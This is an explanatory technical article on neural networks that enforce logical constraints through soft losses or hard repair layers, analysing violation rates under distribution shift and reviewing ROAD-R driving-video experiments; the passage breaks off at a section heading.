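# How well logically constrained neural networks keep their constraints under distribution shift

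## What logical constraints on a network are, and how distribution shift tests them

A neural network learns from examples to turn an input into an output, such as a video frame into a list of the things it shows. People often know in advance that certain outputs must be wrong, such as one that labels an animal a shark but not a fish, or one that says a working traffic light is red and green at once. Ordinary training conveys these facts only through patterns in the data, which a network can fail to learn. Researchers therefore express them as logical constraints, which are rules that every output should satisfy, and apply them in one of two ways. A soft loss is a penalty for breaking constraints that is added to the training objective but is not applied when the network is in use. A hard layer is a final layer, decoder or solver that returns only outputs satisfying the constraints.

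The choice between a soft and a hard method matters most under distribution shift, when the inputs or rules in use differ from those in training. Few experiments test both kinds of method under shift, but a fair amount follows from the definitions alone, and one small example can show most of it.

### Labels, structures and clauses

In multi-label classification, a network assigns each input any subset of a fixed set of K labels, so there are 2^K possible outputs. The network usually computes a separate score between 0 and 1 for each label and predicts the labels whose scores pass a threshold. Nothing in this design prevents the predicted labels from contradicting one another. Multi-label classification belongs to a broader category called structured prediction, in which the output is an object with parts. *Neuro-Symbolic Constraint Programming for Structured Prediction* (2021) lists a sentence's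 sequence of part-of-speech tags and its parse tree as standard examples.

Much of the literature writes constraints as rules of the form "if F then A" or "if F then not A". *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, a survey by Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), gives the examples "if shark then fish" and "if shark then not trout". Any such rule is equivalent to a clause, which is a list of labels or negated labels, at least one of which must hold. For example, "if shark then fish" becomes "not shark or fish".

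The rule that a traffic light cannot be both red and green can be written as the clause "not red or not green". *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) uses it as a running example for a set of driving videos. If the network outputs 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green on one frame, and the threshold is 0.5, it predicts both labels and breaks the rule.

This rule refers only to outputs, but others also refer to the input. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) uses networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of the rules is roughly that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not be the top advice. The "if" part concerns sensor readings, which the network receives and does not predict.

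### The soft loss

Networks are trained by gradient descent, which needs a quantity that changes gradually as the outputs change, but a constraint is either broken or not. The common remedy is a t-norm, a function that extends logical "and" to values between 0 and 1. *T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning* (2019) defines a t-norm T as a function that gives the same result whatever the order or grouping of its arguments, never falls when an argument rises, and satisfies T(x, 1) = x and T(x, 0) = 0. It therefore matches ordinary "and" when every argument is 0 or 1.

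Three t-norms are the most common in practice. Each one, when applied to red and green, gives a degree to which the forbidden combination holds, and that degree can serve as the soft loss.

| t-norm | Formula | Loss at red 0.7, green 0.6 | Slope for red | Slope for green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | x · y | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Gödel | min(x, y) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

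The loss in the ROAD-R paper is 1 minus the relaxed truth value of each clause, summed over all clauses and multiplied by a weight. Suppose "not red" has value 0.3 and "not green" has value 0.4. Under the product t-norm, the clause "not red or not green" then has value 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.58, so its loss before weighting is again 1 − 0.58 = 0.42.

Training adjusts the two numbers according to the slope of the penalty. The product pushes both numbers down, green slightly harder. Gödel pushes only the smaller one. Łukasiewicz pushes both equally but stops once they sum to 1 or less, which is a problem for long conjunctions. If ten labels are each at 0.9, their Łukasiewicz "and" is max(0, 9 − 9) = 0, and training has no slope to follow until the numbers are higher. *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (2021) found that losses built on Łukasiewicz did not train properly until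 its definition was loosened. The product did better than the other two on 20 symbolic problems in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017). It also did best at adding handwritten digits in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), with 91.7% accuracy against 87.5% for Łukasiewicz and 82.9% for Gödel. These comparisons measure how well a system learned its task, not how often its outputs broke a rule.

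The two can come apart, because a soft loss is not a count of violations. Red at 0.51 and green at 0.51 break the rule, with a product loss of only 0.26. Red at 0.95 and green at 0.4 keep it, with a loss of 0.38. Training that lowers the average loss may leave a good many predictions just on the wrong side of the threshold. (Gödel's loss is the exception for this rule: it exceeds 0.5 exactly when both labels pass.)

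### The hard layer

A hard layer keeps the network's outputs if they give an allowed prediction, and otherwise changes them so that they do. In the example, the natural change is to drop green, the label with the lower confidence, and return only "red".

This choice also has a basis in probability. If the two outputs are treated as independent probabilities, "both" has probability 0.42, "red only" 0.28, "green only" 0.18 and "neither" 0.12. With the forbidden "both" removed, "red only" is the most probable. Dividing the three remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.58, gives 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21. Semantic probabilistic layers, which were tested on path-finding and label hierarchies, build this kind of rescaling into the network. Other layers search for the set of label flips with the lowest penalty. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) takes the output variables one at a time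 and shifts each variable's probabilities just far enough that its most probable value is one the rules allow, given the values already fixed.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between encouraging compliance with constraints and enforcing it. A penalty allows a network to violate constraints in some cases in exchange for a better fit elsewhere, while a hard layer does not allow this trade-off.

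### The violation rate, and what a shift can do to it

Let P be the input distribution, and let B be the set of inputs on which the network's prediction breaks at least one constraint. The violation rate under P is the probability P(B).

A soft loss gives a limited guarantee on the training distribution. In *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) prove that the network minimising task error plus ρ times the violation has a violation of at most 1/ρ + u, where u is an upper bound on the lowest violation that any network of that design can reach. They measure violation as the average probability that the network puts on forbidden outputs, which is closely related to the violation rate. With ρ = 20 and a design that can fully satisfy the constraints (u = 0), the bound is 5%. But the theorem applies to the ideal minimiser over the whole distribution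 P, and real training uses only a finite sample of inputs. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), a network trained with a penalty reached zero penalty at the points checked during training but still violated the constraint between them. According to *DiffSlack* (2026), a penalty's success depends on its weight, the quality of the optimisation, and how well the training data cover the inputs that matter.

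Now let the inputs come from a different distribution Q. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A, which is to say the most that the two distributions can disagree about the probability of anything. B is one such event. Therefore

Q(B) ≤ P(B) + TV(P, Q).

This bound cannot be tightened in general. Suppose a network never breaks a rule on daytime frames and always breaks it on night frames. If it is trained only on daytime frames and then used where 30% of frames come from the night, the distance between the two distributions is 0.3, and the violation rate rises from 0 to exactly 0.3. If every frame comes from the night, the distance is 1, and a network that never broke the rule in training can break it on every frame.

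The inequality resembles an older one about error. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes this older bound, in which the error on a new distribution is at most the error on the old one, plus the distance between the two distributions, plus a term for changes in how inputs map to labels. The bound on violations does not need that last term, because the true label does not affect whether an output breaks a rule stated over outputs.

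For images, the distance is usually close to 1, so the bound rules out almost nothing. For example, if a classifier can tell day frames from night frames 99% of the time on an even mix, the distance is at least 0.98. The bound is also looser than necessary. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) criticizes the error bound for allowing any set of errors, whereas a given kind of network can fail only in certain patterns. B is restricted in the same way. The bound shows that a low violation rate in training cannot, without further assumptions, guarantee a low one after a large shift, but experiments are needed to measure how much the rate actually changes.

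### Why an exact hard layer has rate zero everywhere

With an exact hard layer, B, the set of inputs whose outputs violate the constraints, is empty, so the violation rate is zero under P, Q and every other distribution. Konathala and colleagues define compliance as satisfying the rules for every possible input, so their definition doesn't depend on a distribution either.

This holds only under certain conditions, the first being that the rules are satisfiable. If they contradict one another on some input, no allowed output exists there. The layer of Leino and colleagues then returns a special symbol meaning "no answer", which their definition permits only in such cases. Without this restriction, a system that never answered would count as safe.

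The rules must also be stated over the outputs. The layer can check "not red or not green" because it has both yes-or-no values. For "if a pedestrian is in the road, the car stops", it has only the network's own label for "pedestrian". If the network misses the person, the output satisfies the rule as written and the car drives on. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue for symbolic solvers because these certify each output, but they qualify the guarantee for NeurASP, in which a network reads the digits of a Sudoku grid and a logic solver completes it. NeurASP satisfies every constraint "given perceived inputs", so a misread digit yields a valid solution to the wrong puzzle. Rules about the input are safe where the layer can test the input directly, as with the numerical readings in the aircraft case.

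The solver must also finish in time. The ROAD-R paper notes that finding the allowed prediction with the fewest changed labels is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long searches in the worst case. The repairs in that paper took about a millisecond. But in a path-finding test on 30-by-30 maps, the exact methods that Konathala and colleagues used for comparison ran out of time, while their own layer returned a valid path every time. A developer whose solver times out must either release the unrepaired output, losing the guarantee of zero violations, or give no answer.

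An implementation can also violate constraints that the mathematics guarantees. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026) used a published constraint layer for numerical data, and had to fix a bug in the layer's algebra and run it at double precision to get valid outputs on every row. For curved numerical constraints, an exact solution may not be available. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the output step by step and proves that, under regularity conditions, the result satisfies the constraints to within a tolerance the user chooses.

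### What a repair can cost in accuracy

Exact match counts a prediction as right only if every label in it is right. If the true labels always obey the rules and the layer changes only predictions that break them, repair cannot lower exact match. Any prediction the layer changes must have had at least one wrong label, so it already scored zero, and the other scores stay the same.

The argument doesn't depend on the data distribution, so it holds under any shift that leaves the rules true. Leino and colleagues prove the analogous result for a network that picks a single class. Their layer keeps the network's top class whenever the rules allow some ordering of the classes with that class on top, so it can turn a right answer into a wrong one only if the rules exclude the right answer.

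Scores that count labels one by one don't have this protection. Repairing "red and green" to "red" has the following effect in each possible case.

| What the light really shows | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | gained |
| Green | 1 | 2 | missed both times |
| Neither (amber) | 2 | 1 | missed both times |

When the light is green, the network had one label right and one wrong, and the repair removes the right one. Over many frames like this, repair increases the number of wrong labels if the light is green more than half the time. By the probabilities worked out above, the light is green in 31% of cases, so repair reduces the number of wrong labels on average. But those probabilities come from the network's own confidence. If a shift makes the network overrate red, the light can be green in more than half of these frames, and the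 layer then lowers per-label accuracy, although exact match still cannot fall.

Exact match and per-label error favour different predictions even when the probabilities are trustworthy. Nguyen, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2020) explain why in *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers*. The best prediction for exact match is the most probable combination of labels, while the best prediction for per-label error includes every label whose own probability exceeds one half. Once the forbidden combination is removed, red has a probability of 0.48 and green 0.31, so the best per-label prediction is neither. The expected number of wrong labels is then 0.79, compared with 0.83 for predicting red alone. But predicting neither has only a 21% chance of being an exact match, compared with 48% for red. A benchmark's choice of score can therefore determine whether a hard layer appears to help.

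Wang and colleagues cover the case where the layer outputs rescaled probabilities and the score is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true labels. If the true labels always obey the rule, enforcing it lowers the average cross-entropy by exactly the average of −log(probability on allowed outputs before rescaling). In the example, the reduction is −log 0.58, or about 0.54. It is the same whether the light is red, green or neither, because rescaling multiplies the probability of every allowed combination by the same factor.

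Their analysis also shows that strict enforcement hurts when a rule is false for some real cases, because it rules out the correct output in those cases. A milder version, which only lowers the probability of forbidden outputs, can reduce the cross-entropy if and only if the network violates the rule more often than real cases do.

The soft loss can lower accuracy in a different way. It narrows the set of networks that training will settle on, which helps when labelled data are scarce. But it also pulls training away from the network with the lowest task error whenever that network doesn't also have the fewest violations. Wang and colleagues bound the extra error by ρ times the gap in violation between those two networks, and show that the bound can be reached even when the rule is always true. A heavier penalty therefore lowers the violation rate on P but may also lower accuracy on P.

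### Four kinds of shift

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not. In concept shift, that relation changes. A slightly finer division is useful for constrained networks, because it matters whether the rules remain true and whether anyone has to write new ones.

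In the simplest kind of shift, the inputs look different but the rules stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then works at night. Because the rules still hold, an exact layer still produces zero violations and exact match keeps its protection, but the labels can be wrong. If a neon shop sign leads the network to score red at 0.7 and green at 0.6, the layer will return "red", which obeys the rule but is incorrect. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) proposes the general principle that an output inherits the limits of every fitted component on the path that leads to it, and that only what a system computes exactly carries over to unfamiliar data. This is contentious as a claim about all generalisation, but for constraints it means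 that the layer secures consistency while the network still supplies the content. Chen (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, found this content to be fragile, since models of images and text that had learned simple visual deduction tasks to high accuracy failed when the look of the inputs changed and the rules did not.

Shifts to new combinations or sizes arrange familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. Examples include longer sums than those in training, a Tower of Hanoi with more disks, and a Sudoku grid with fewer printed digits. Marra and colleagues cite encouraging results on longer sums and larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles for systems that combine networks with logic. Larger problems often need more clauses, but the same template generates them. A solver can take the longer list without retraining, whereas a soft loss has no term for clauses that did not exist during training.

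A new place or genre usually changes several things at once. WILDS, a family of benchmarks for distribution shift, splits its data by source. *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (2024) reports that the wildlife photographs come from 243 camera traps for training and 48 for testing, while tissue slides are split by hospital and satellite images by country. Lighting, equipment and the frequency of each label all change across these splits. Sometimes the rules change too. British traffic lights show red and amber together before turning green, so the rule "not red or not amber", correct in many countries, is false in Britain.

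That last case is close to a change in the rules themselves. The medical example in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) is a revised treatment protocol, after which the same patient should get a different decision. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its learned concepts are then reused in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. A hard layer with the old rules keeps a violation rate of zero against those rules under any shift. Against the new rules, the violation rate can be anything, and exact match is no longer protected because the layer may overwrite correct predictions. Someone can replace the rules in the layer without changing the network, provided the network's labels still mean what they mean in the new rules. A soft loss has already shaped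 the network's weights, so undoing its effect takes more training.

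## Road events with 243 constraints (ROAD-R)

In the ROAD-R paper, the source of the red-and-green traffic light example above, Giunchiglia and colleagues compared soft losses with hard repair on the same detectors, videos and rules. They did not test distribution shift, so their results show how often networks break rules, and what drawbacks each remedy has, only when the inputs resemble the training data.

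### The videos and the rules

ROAD-R adds rules to an older dataset, *ROAD*. Singh, Akrigg and colleagues (2021) built *ROAD* by annotating 22 videos, about 170 minutes in total, filmed from a car driving through Oxford. On each frame they drew a box around every traffic light and every active road user (parked cars don't count), and recorded what it was, what it was doing and where it was relative to the filming car. This gave about 560,000 boxes on 122,000 frames.

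ROAD-R uses 41 labels: 10 for agents (such as "pedestrian" or "bus"), 19 for actions (such as "turn left", or "red" for a traffic light) and 12 for locations (such as "left pavement"). A detector has to find the boxes and give each one a set of labels. Each constraint applies to the labels on a single box.

Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote rules by hand, dropped any that followed from the others, and then kept only those that every true label set in the dataset obeys, which left 243 clauses. Of these, 214 forbid a pair of labels, as in "a traffic light cannot turn left". Another 27 list what may accompany a label, as in "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". The last two require every box to have an agent label and every agent except a traffic light to have a location label.

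There are 2^41 possible label sets, about 2.2 trillion. Only 4,985,868 of them, or about one in 441,000, satisfy all 243 constraints.

Only rules that the annotations obey were kept. This excluded the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, which is true but which some of the annotations break by mistake. The rule that a traffic light cannot be red and amber at once was kept, although it is false in Britain. The annotations obey it because Singh and colleagues allowed each light only one colour at a time, so no score computed from these labels can show that the rule is false for real lights.

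### Why the test is in-distribution

Singh and colleagues set aside four videos for testing, one each in sunny, overcast, snowy and night-time conditions. They split the other 18 into training and validation videos in three ways. The example commands in the ROAD-R code notes use the first split, whose 15 training videos also cover all four conditions (seven sunny, four overcast, one snowy and three at night).

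All the footage comes from the Oxford RobotCar Dataset, a collection of more than 100 drives along the same route over more than a year. The test videos therefore show the same city through the same camera, in conditions that also appear in the training videos. Only the proportions differ, with snow and night making up half of the test videos but four of the 15 training videos.

### Six detectors without constraints

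The six detectors use the 3D-RetinaNet design, which takes in eight frames at a time, proposes boxes, and scores each box from 0 to 1 for every label. They differ in the component that extracts features from the video, which is C2D, I3D, RCN, RCLSTM, RCGRU or SlowFast. These components date from 2017 to 2019.

The measure of accuracy is frame mean average precision (f-mAP). Each label has its own ranking of the detected boxes, ordered by their score for that label. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with a true box of that label is at least half of their combined area. Average precision is high when the correct boxes come first in the ranking and few true boxes are missing. The f-mAP is the mean over all 41 labels, in percent, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

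Without constraints, the detectors scored between 27.57 (C2D) and 30.78 (RCGRU). Giunchiglia and colleagues turned the detectors' outputs into label sets at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and checked each set against the rules. More than 90% of predictions broke at least one rule at every threshold, rising to 99% at 0.9, and most predictions broke about two. All six detectors labelled some traffic lights both red and green. RCGRU was more accurate than C2D but broke the rules more often.

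The 90% figure depends on what counts as a prediction. At a threshold of 1, no label passes, and Giunchiglia and colleagues report that every prediction violates exactly two rules. Those must be the two rules that require an agent and a location. A box with no labels therefore counts as a prediction with two violations, which is close to the average they found at ordinary thresholds. Detectors propose many low-scoring boxes, so a good part of the 90% may consist of boxes that any user would discard.

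An independent rerun supports this reading. For a master's thesis, *Combining Deep Learning and Logical Constraints on ROAD-R*, Packo (2024) retrained the RCGRU detector and counted only boxes with at least one predicted label. The violation rate was roughly 40% at thresholds of 0.3 to 0.4 and far higher at both extremes. Packo argues that a low threshold lets through too many labels, which breaks the rules that forbid certain pairs of labels, while a high one lets through too few, which breaks the rules that require labels. Packo also used different test videos, holding out three of the other 18 because the official test labels are not public. Even so, the lower figure is probably closer to what someone viewing the detector's output would see, though it is still very high for rules this basic.

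### Soft losses

Giunchiglia and colleagues retrained each detector with a soft loss, using each of the three t-norms and weights of 1, 10 and 100. For each detector and t-norm, they report the result with the weight that gave the best f-mAP, which was never 100. Accuracy rose in 11 of these 18 results, fell in six and stayed the same in one. The Łukasiewicz loss did best, with an average gain of about 0.7 points, compared with about 0.2 for the product loss and almost nothing for the Gödel loss.

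None of the soft losses significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. The 2023 journal version has the same main results and adds a chart for RCLSTM, in which all three penalised networks break a rule in at least 90% of predictions. Under Packo's stricter count, the network without any penalty had a lower violation rate at almost every threshold than any of the networks trained with Łukasiewicz losses at weights of 1, 5 and 10.

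This is surprising, since the penalty is meant to discourage violations. One possible reason is how t-norms treat long clauses. "There must be an agent" is an "or" over ten labels, and the Łukasiewicz value of an "or" is the sum of its parts, capped at 1. If a detector gives each of the ten agents a score of 0.1, the sum is 1 and the penalty is zero, even though every score is far below a threshold of 0.5. The product t-norm gives the same clause a value of 0.65. Only the Gödel t-norm, which takes the largest score, rates the clause as mostly false, at 0.1.

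Another possible reason is that most places in a frame are empty. The detector scores tens of thousands of candidate positions, and at nearly all of them ordinary training pushes every label's score towards 0, while the two rules that require labels push scores up. Moriyama, Inoue and colleagues (2024) avoided this conflict in *MOD-CL* by applying the penalty only at positions where some label already scored above 0.5. They did this mainly to save computation, but they also note that the rules penalise empty label sets and so risk raising the scores of every box. Neither explanation has been tested directly on the six detectors.

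If soft losses don't reduce violations here, their value is as an extra training signal. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2024) varied the amount of labelled data for RCGRU. With 20% of the labels, the Gödel loss raised f-mAP from 26.81 to 30.76. With all the labels, the Gödel loss lowered f-mAP from 33.39 to 32.16, and only the Łukasiewicz loss helped, raising it to 34.42. The paper also applied the penalty to unlabelled frames, which is possible because the penalty doesn't depend on labels. The detector first trained on 10% labelled data without the penalty, and then another 10% of unlabelled data was added. With the product loss, f-mAP reached 27.24, against 24.49 for the plain detector.

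That fits the earlier point that a penalty helps when labelled data are scarce. But Stoian and colleagues report only accuracy, at the best training epoch on the validation videos, and no violation rates.

Soft losses at this scale also need a lot of memory. Stoian and colleagues estimate that a direct implementation, which stores a value for every combination of candidate position, rule and label, would need over 100 GiB of graphics memory. They reduce this to less than 25 GiB by skipping the labels that a rule doesn't mention, since most rules mention only two of the 41.

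### Repair as a search for the cheapest correction

The hard method corrects the trained network's labels for each box without changing the network itself. CCN+, a later layer for the same dataset, instead trains together with the network. Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote the correction as a weighted partial MaxSAT problem, in which a solver must satisfy every clause in one group and may break clauses in another group at a penalty. The 243 rules are the compulsory clauses. The 41 optional clauses, one per label, each state that the label keeps its predicted value. The solver returns the allowed label set with the lowest total penalty.

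Each label the solver changes gets a new score just across the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the solver removes the label "green", which had a score of 0.6, its score becomes 0.499.

The solver's corrections depend on the penalty for changing each label, and Giunchiglia and colleagues tried three ways of setting it. The first gives every change the same penalty, so the solver changes as few labels as possible. The second sets the penalty to the label's average precision, so the solver tends to change labels the detector is bad at predicting. The third multiplies the average precision by the detector's confidence in the current prediction.

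In one example from Packo's thesis, the network gave a cyclist three incompatible labels: "cyclist" at 0.79, "pedestrian" at 0.56 and "push object" at 0.52. Nothing can be both a cyclist and a pedestrian, and only pedestrians push objects, so the solver must drop either "cyclist" alone or both of the other labels. The last two rows show Packo's own policies, which ignore reliability and use only the detector's confidence.

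| Price of changing a label | Dropping "cyclist" | Dropping "pedestrian" and "push object" | Agent after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all | 1 | 2 | pedestrian (wrong) |
| Reliability | 70.8 | 74.8 | pedestrian (wrong) |
| Reliability × confidence | 55.9 | 41.7 | cyclist (right) |
| Confidence | 0.79 | 1.08 | pedestrian (wrong) |
| −1 / log(confidence) | 4.24 | 3.25 | cyclist (right) |

The logarithmic price climbs steeply as confidence nears 1, so one very confident label can outweigh two doubtful ones.

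On the test videos, changing the fewest labels lowered f-mAP for all six detectors. The losses were small, from 0.16 points (C2D, 27.57 to 27.41) to 0.40 (RCLSTM). One likely cause is that the solver has no basis for choosing between corrections that change the same number of labels. If a box lacks an agent label, for example, adding "bus" counts as one change, and so does adding "pedestrian". The two policies that use reliability never lowered f-mAP, and raised it by at most 0.18 points.

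Another of Packo's frames suggests that the last result is weaker than it sounds. The network gave a pedestrian only the label "move away", so the repair had to add an agent and a location. Both reliability-based policies added "emergency vehicle" and "parking", because those labels had average precisions of 0% and 0.03% and changing them carried almost no penalty. The correct labels, "pedestrian" (0.48) and "left pavement" (0.25), had the detector's highest scores in their groups.

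Such mistakes barely affect f-mAP, because a false "emergency vehicle" can lower only that label's average precision, which is already zero. Reliability-based repair can therefore fill gaps with the labels that the detector is worst at detecting without lowering f-mAP. Packo found that the two confidence-based policies consistently did better than the original three.

The guarantee of zero violations also holds only at the threshold used for the repair. For C2D, the best result with the third policy came from repairing at 0.9. Suppose a box has scores of 0.95 for "traffic light", 0.7 for "red" and 0.6 for "green". At a threshold of 0.9, the only label is "traffic light", which is allowed, so the solver changes nothing. At a threshold of 0.5, the same scores label the light both red and green. The f-mAP is computed from the whole ranking of scores, so it also reflects thresholds that the guarantee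 does not cover.

### Both methods together

Three soft losses, three repairs and three combinations of a loss and a repair give nine variants of each detector, 54 in all. Giunchiglia and colleagues used only the third repair policy in the combinations. These are the f-mAP scores with the Łukasiewicz loss, the most successful of the three losses at this overlap setting.

| Detector | No constraints | Repair, fewest changes | Repair, reliability × confidence | Soft loss | Soft loss and repair |
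|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 27.57 | 27.86 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.03 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.78 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.63 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.47 | 28.56 |

RCGRU with both the soft loss and the repair has the highest score of all 54 variants, 31.81 against 30.78 without constraints, and no violations at its chosen threshold. Nearly all of the gain comes from the soft loss, which reaches 31.78 by itself, while the repair eliminates the violations. The soft loss also accounts for nearly all of the gain under a stricter overlap requirement, where boxes must have a shared area of at least 75%. RCGRU then goes from 15.98 to 17.26 with the loss and to 17.27 with the repair added.

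SlowFast is an exception, since the Łukasiewicz loss makes it worse. Its best variant combines the Gödel loss with repair and scores 28.98. But the Gödel loss lowers RCGRU's score by 1.21 points, so a developer could not have picked a t-norm for one detector from results on another.

### How far to trust the differences

Most of these differences are below one point, and each is based on a single number. Neither Giunchiglia and colleagues nor the code notes give a spread over repeated training runs. Training the same detector twice from different random starting points usually gives slightly different scores, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are more than random variation.

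A bigger problem is that the settings may have been chosen on the test videos. For every repair, the reported score is the best from nine thresholds. In the code notes, the reliability figures come from the validation videos, as they should, but the examples then run the repair on the test videos and score it there with a script that tries all nine thresholds. Neither the paper nor the notes describes choosing a threshold on the validation videos first. The best threshold for the same network also changes with the overlap setting, as one would expect if the top score were picked each time. For I3D with reliability-based repair, for instance, it is 0.5 in one table and 0.8 in the other. The paper reports the best loss weight but doesn't explain how it was chosen.

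Picking the best of nine thresholds makes every repair policy look better than it is. Changing the fewest labels still lost accuracy on all six detectors, so that result is fairly safe. The finding that reliability-based repair never hurts is much less safe, because a policy that made no difference on average would often match or beat the baseline at one of the nine thresholds.

The gain from the Łukasiewicz loss is harder to judge. It helped four detectors, hurt one and left one unchanged. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least four of the five detectors that changed would improve about 19% of the time, and the detectors aren't independent trials because they share training and test videos. The result for RCGRU has some further support. On the validation videos, Stoian and colleagues found a gain of 1.03 points from Łukasiewicz and a loss of 1.23 from Gödel, very close to the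 1.00 and 1.21 on the test videos. So the effect on this detector probably isn't peculiar to the four test videos, though luck in training could still play a part.

The main result about violations doesn't depend on any of this. The unconstrained detectors break rules at every threshold, and exact repair brings the violation rate to zero at its operating threshold, however that threshold was chosen.

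### Newer detectors and darker streets

The violation rates date from 2022 and come from detectors that were already a few years old. Researchers have since tested newer detectors on ROAD-R, mostly because of a competition at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. According to ROAD-R's *Getting Started* page, one of the competition's two tasks accepted only label sets that satisfy every rule. The organisers ranked entries by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted labels that are right) and recall (the share of true labels that the system finds).

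Moriyama and colleagues entered the competition with YOLOv8, a detector from 2023, and the same MaxSAT solver as in the original paper. They discard any box without an agent score above the threshold, so their detector cannot break the rule that every box must have an agent. With repair, it reached an F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.40 for the baseline. Adding a product soft loss during training raised the F1 to 0.61, mainly because recall rose from 0.44 to 0.54.

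This is a much larger benefit from combining the two methods than any in the original paper, but the scores are not comparable. F1 is calculated from the final label sets, where a wrong correction counts directly, while f-mAP is calculated from rankings. The penalty also worked differently, applying only where the detector had already found something. A soft loss may be most useful for giving the solver better scores to work from. Moriyama and colleagues don't report violations before repair, so we can't tell from their results whether a stronger detector breaks fewer rules. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) tests soft losses on American footage, but again with I3D.

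ROAD also contains a distribution shift. The second of its three splits puts all the night videos in the validation set and none in the training set. Singh and colleagues trained an I3D detector on this split, and its f-mAP for agents was 17.2 on the night videos and 40.9 on the mixed test videos. The shift may not account for the whole gap, because night footage may be harder even for a network trained on it.

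Neither Singh and colleagues nor Giunchiglia and colleagues report how often a detector breaks the rules on those night videos. The rate could well rise. If darkness lowers scores overall, more boxes will lack an agent or a location and so break the two rules that require them. Exact repair would still bring the rate to zero, but it would have to add more labels that the detector did not predict. The rules and the annotations for the night videos are public, so anyone with a trained detector could measure the rate.

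## Constraint layers trained together with the network on ROAD-R

MaxSAT repair removes every violation at its threshold, but the detector learns nothing from the rules. *2022 Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop Poster* (2022), which is about the dataset, lists this as a drawback. The alternative is to train the network with the hard constraint layer on top, computing the loss on the corrected outputs so that the network adjusts to the correction. On ROAD-R, this appears to raise accuracy more than repair does. All of these driving results come from the same Oxford videos, so they don't test distribution shift either.

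### Teaching a network to rely on its layer

The approach began with label hierarchies. In Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, the layer for "if shark then fish" leaves the shark score unchanged and sets the fish score to the larger of the two. The fish score is then never below the shark score, so the rule holds at every threshold.

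Adding the layer and training with ordinary cross-entropy can raise the score of a wrong label. Suppose the picture shows a trout, and the network gives 0.3 for shark and 0.1 for fish. The layer raises fish to 0.3 because every shark is a fish. The loss is then −ln(0.7) for shark plus −ln(0.3) for fish, and both terms depend on the shark score. The slope of the loss is zero with respect to the network's own fish score and 1/0.7 − 1/0.3, or about −1.9, with respect to the shark score, so training raises the shark score.

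Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz fix this by changing the loss. When fish is a true label, the fish term can use only the network's own fish score and the scores of subclasses that are also true labels. Shark is not a true label here, so the term uses the fish score of 0.1. The slopes become +1.4 for shark and −10 for fish, so training lowers the shark score and raises the fish score. The fault in the ordinary loss gets worse in deep hierarchies. If a wrong label has ten correct superclasses and outscores them all, ordinary cross-entropy keeps raising its score until it reaches 10/11, or about 0.91.

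A network trained this way can rely on the layer for some of its predictions. In a small test, the inputs were points in a square, one label covered a small rectangle, and its superclass covered that rectangle and a larger one. When the two rectangles were separate, the network relied on the layer to predict the superclass for every point in the small rectangle. It did so for 85% of the points when the rectangles partly overlapped, and for none when the small rectangle was inside the larger one.

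The coherent-by-construction network (CCN) extends the method from hierarchies to rules of the form "if these labels and not those, then this label". Its constraint layer raises the score of the label in the "then" part to at least the lowest value among the conditions, counting "not x" as 1 minus the score of x. The layer finds the smallest set of labels that must be added, in time proportional to the number of rules, if no label depends on its own negation through a chain of rules.

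CCN only adds labels, which makes it a poor fit for driving. Its rules need a label in the "then" part, and "not red or not green" has none to put there. Of ROAD-R's 243 clauses, 214 forbid a pair of labels in this way. The rule that every box needs an agent can be written only as something like "if none of the other nine agents, then bus", which would make the layer add "bus" to every box that lacked an agent.

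### CCN+ and a worked example

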